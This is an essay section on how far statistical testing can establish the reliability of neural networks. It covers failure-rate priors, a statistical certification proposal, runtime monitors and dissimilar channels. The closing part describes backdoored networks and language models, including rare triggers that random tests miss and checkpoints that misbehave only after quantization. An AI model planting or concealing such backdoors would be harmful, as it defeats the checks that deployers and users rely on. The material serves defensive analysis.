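### Why past success adds little

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, conclude that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer with no prior opinion should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. By the same formula, its chance of running for another 10,000 hours without failing is 1 in 11. A 1,000-hour test can therefore justify confidence in a million hours of failure-free operation only if there was already good reason to expect it before the test.

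A reliable development process provides only limited prior confidence of this kind. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), again assuming no prior opinion. A converter that has handled ten networks correctly would therefore have a 1 in 12 chance of failing on the eleventh. This estimate is too pessimistic if engineers understand the converter well, but a good record alone can't justify skipping tests of a new artifact.

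The same arithmetic applies to avionics software, and DO-178C doesn't require tests to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the aviation requirement for catastrophic failures excluded software faults. Developers combine tests with reviews, traceability and coverage. This doesn't produce a failure rate either, but engineers can read the code and see why it should work. A network's developers have much less evidence besides tests, so they rely more on tests for the same confidence.

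### A statistical certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes basing regulation on statistical tests. A regulator first sets an acceptable failure rate and the variations a system must tolerate, such as glare or scratches on a camera lens. The developer then tests the deployed system without needing access to its weights.

A tool called RoMA creates random variations of an image and, for each one, records the highest score that the network gives to any wrong class. It fits a bell curve to these scores, rescaling them first if necessary, and calculates how often a wrong class would score above a set limit. Another tool, gRoMA, averages the results for many images and adds a margin for sampling error.

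The bell curve lets RoMA estimate failure rates too low to observe directly, but it is also the method's weak point. A rate of one in a billion corresponds to a score six standard deviations above the average. A sample of a few thousand rarely contains a score beyond four, so the estimate depends on the curve having the right shape where there are no data. RoMA's estimates were off by less than 1% in one comparison with exact calculations on small collision-avoidance networks. This result is encouraging for rates of a few percent but provides little evidence that the estimates are accurate at one in a billion.

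The sampling margin is a bigger obstacle. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true value. For 99% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, gRoMA needs about 23,000 images. The number grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a margin of one in a billion would take about 2.3 billion billion images. Levy and Perl use one failure in a billion hours as the limit in their example of an automatic braking system. The example illustrates the procedure but doesn't report a measured failure rate, and it is hard to see how a developer could complete the procedure at that limit.

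The proposal is more convincing for limits of around 1% or 0.1%, and having a regulator choose the limit publicly is useful in itself. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random samples can miss a narrow region where the system fails badly, and that the certificate doesn't cover malicious attacks. Language models' scores often don't follow a bell curve when the variations are random typos, which invalidates the formal guarantee, though the estimates can still be accurate.

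### Narrower use, monitors and second channels

If tests can't show that a network is reliable enough, engineers can make the system depend on it less, for example by restricting where it operates. In an unfinished run of their simulation, Durand and colleagues estimated that the runway detector failed 58 times in 10,000 approaches, against a limit of one. They suggest using it only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the limit.

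Another option is a monitor, a separate program that checks the network's output during the flight. Durand and colleagues' monitor checks whether the detected corners form a plausible runway and whether the estimated position has suddenly jumped. The aircraft can also compare the result with its other navigation systems. If the network makes a mistake on one approach in 1,000 and the monitor misses one mistake in 100, one approach in 100,000 has an undetected mistake. To support the one-in-100 figure, the monitor must catch every mistake in a representative sample of about 300. Collecting that sample takes roughly 300,000 approaches, as many as a direct test would need, unless the team can produce realistic mistakes more quickly in simulation.

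Monitors work well for tasks with physical or legal limits. A short conventional program can prevent a shopping assistant from refunding more than $50, whatever the language model writes. It is much harder to check whether medical advice is sound, and a second language model used as the checker may make the same mistakes.

Engineers can also use dissimilar channels, in which separately developed programs do the same job and their outputs are put to a vote. Butler and Finelli show that the reliability of this arrangement depends heavily on whether the programs fail independently. Suppose three programs each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the chance that voting fails within an hour is about 1 in 90 million. If they don't, it could be as high as 1 in 100. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs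 and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

One reason is that some inputs are difficult for every version. Suppose 1% of runway images are foggy, and each of two networks misses half of those and no others. Each network then misses 0.5% of all images. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same image about once in 40,000 images. But they both miss one image in 400, even if their mistakes within the foggy images are unrelated.

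Dissimilar channels are still worthwhile. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that such channels provide some increase in reliability over a single version. To protect against conversion faults, the channels need different converters and preferably different processors.

### Faults that someone put there

All these calculations assume that failures occur at random. Suppose someone has trained a network to misbehave on inputs containing a pattern that occurs by chance in one input in a billion. A million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of including the pattern. The measured failure rate may be correct for ordinary inputs but irrelevant to an attack, because the attacker decides when the pattern appears.

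In a language model, the trigger can be much rarer. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 billion billion five-word sequences, so testers have practically no chance of finding a five-word trigger by trying sequences at random.

In a conventional program, a backdoor often needs a branch, such as a comparison with a secret password. A coverage tool would report that no test had taken the branch, and an engineer could read the code to find out why it was there. A neural network's backdoor needs no such branch because it can use the same instructions and many of the same neurons as normal behaviour.

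Comparing the deployed network with its reference checkpoint reveals the trigger only if the test inputs include it. A team that has a clean checkpoint can instead check that applying the rounding rule to the original weights reproduces every stored weight, which would expose tampering during conversion. But attackers can also prepare a checkpoint that behaves normally until it is correctly quantized, and the quantized weights would all pass this check.

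A narrow operating domain gives much better protection if it is small enough to test completely. A network that reads four switches with 16 positions each has only 65,536 possible inputs. A team can run them all on the deployed program and rule out a hidden trigger, provided the program keeps no memory of earlier inputs. A camera or a text box has far too many possible inputs for this.

For those systems, a monitor is more useful than further random tests, because it can enforce a limit, such as $50 on refunds, whether the model made a mistake or someone sabotaged it. Dissimilar channels, such as two separately trained networks, may also work better against sabotage than against accidents. Fog can make both networks fail at once, but an attacker who wants both to respond to the same trigger has to tamper with both, or with a tool or source of training data that they share.
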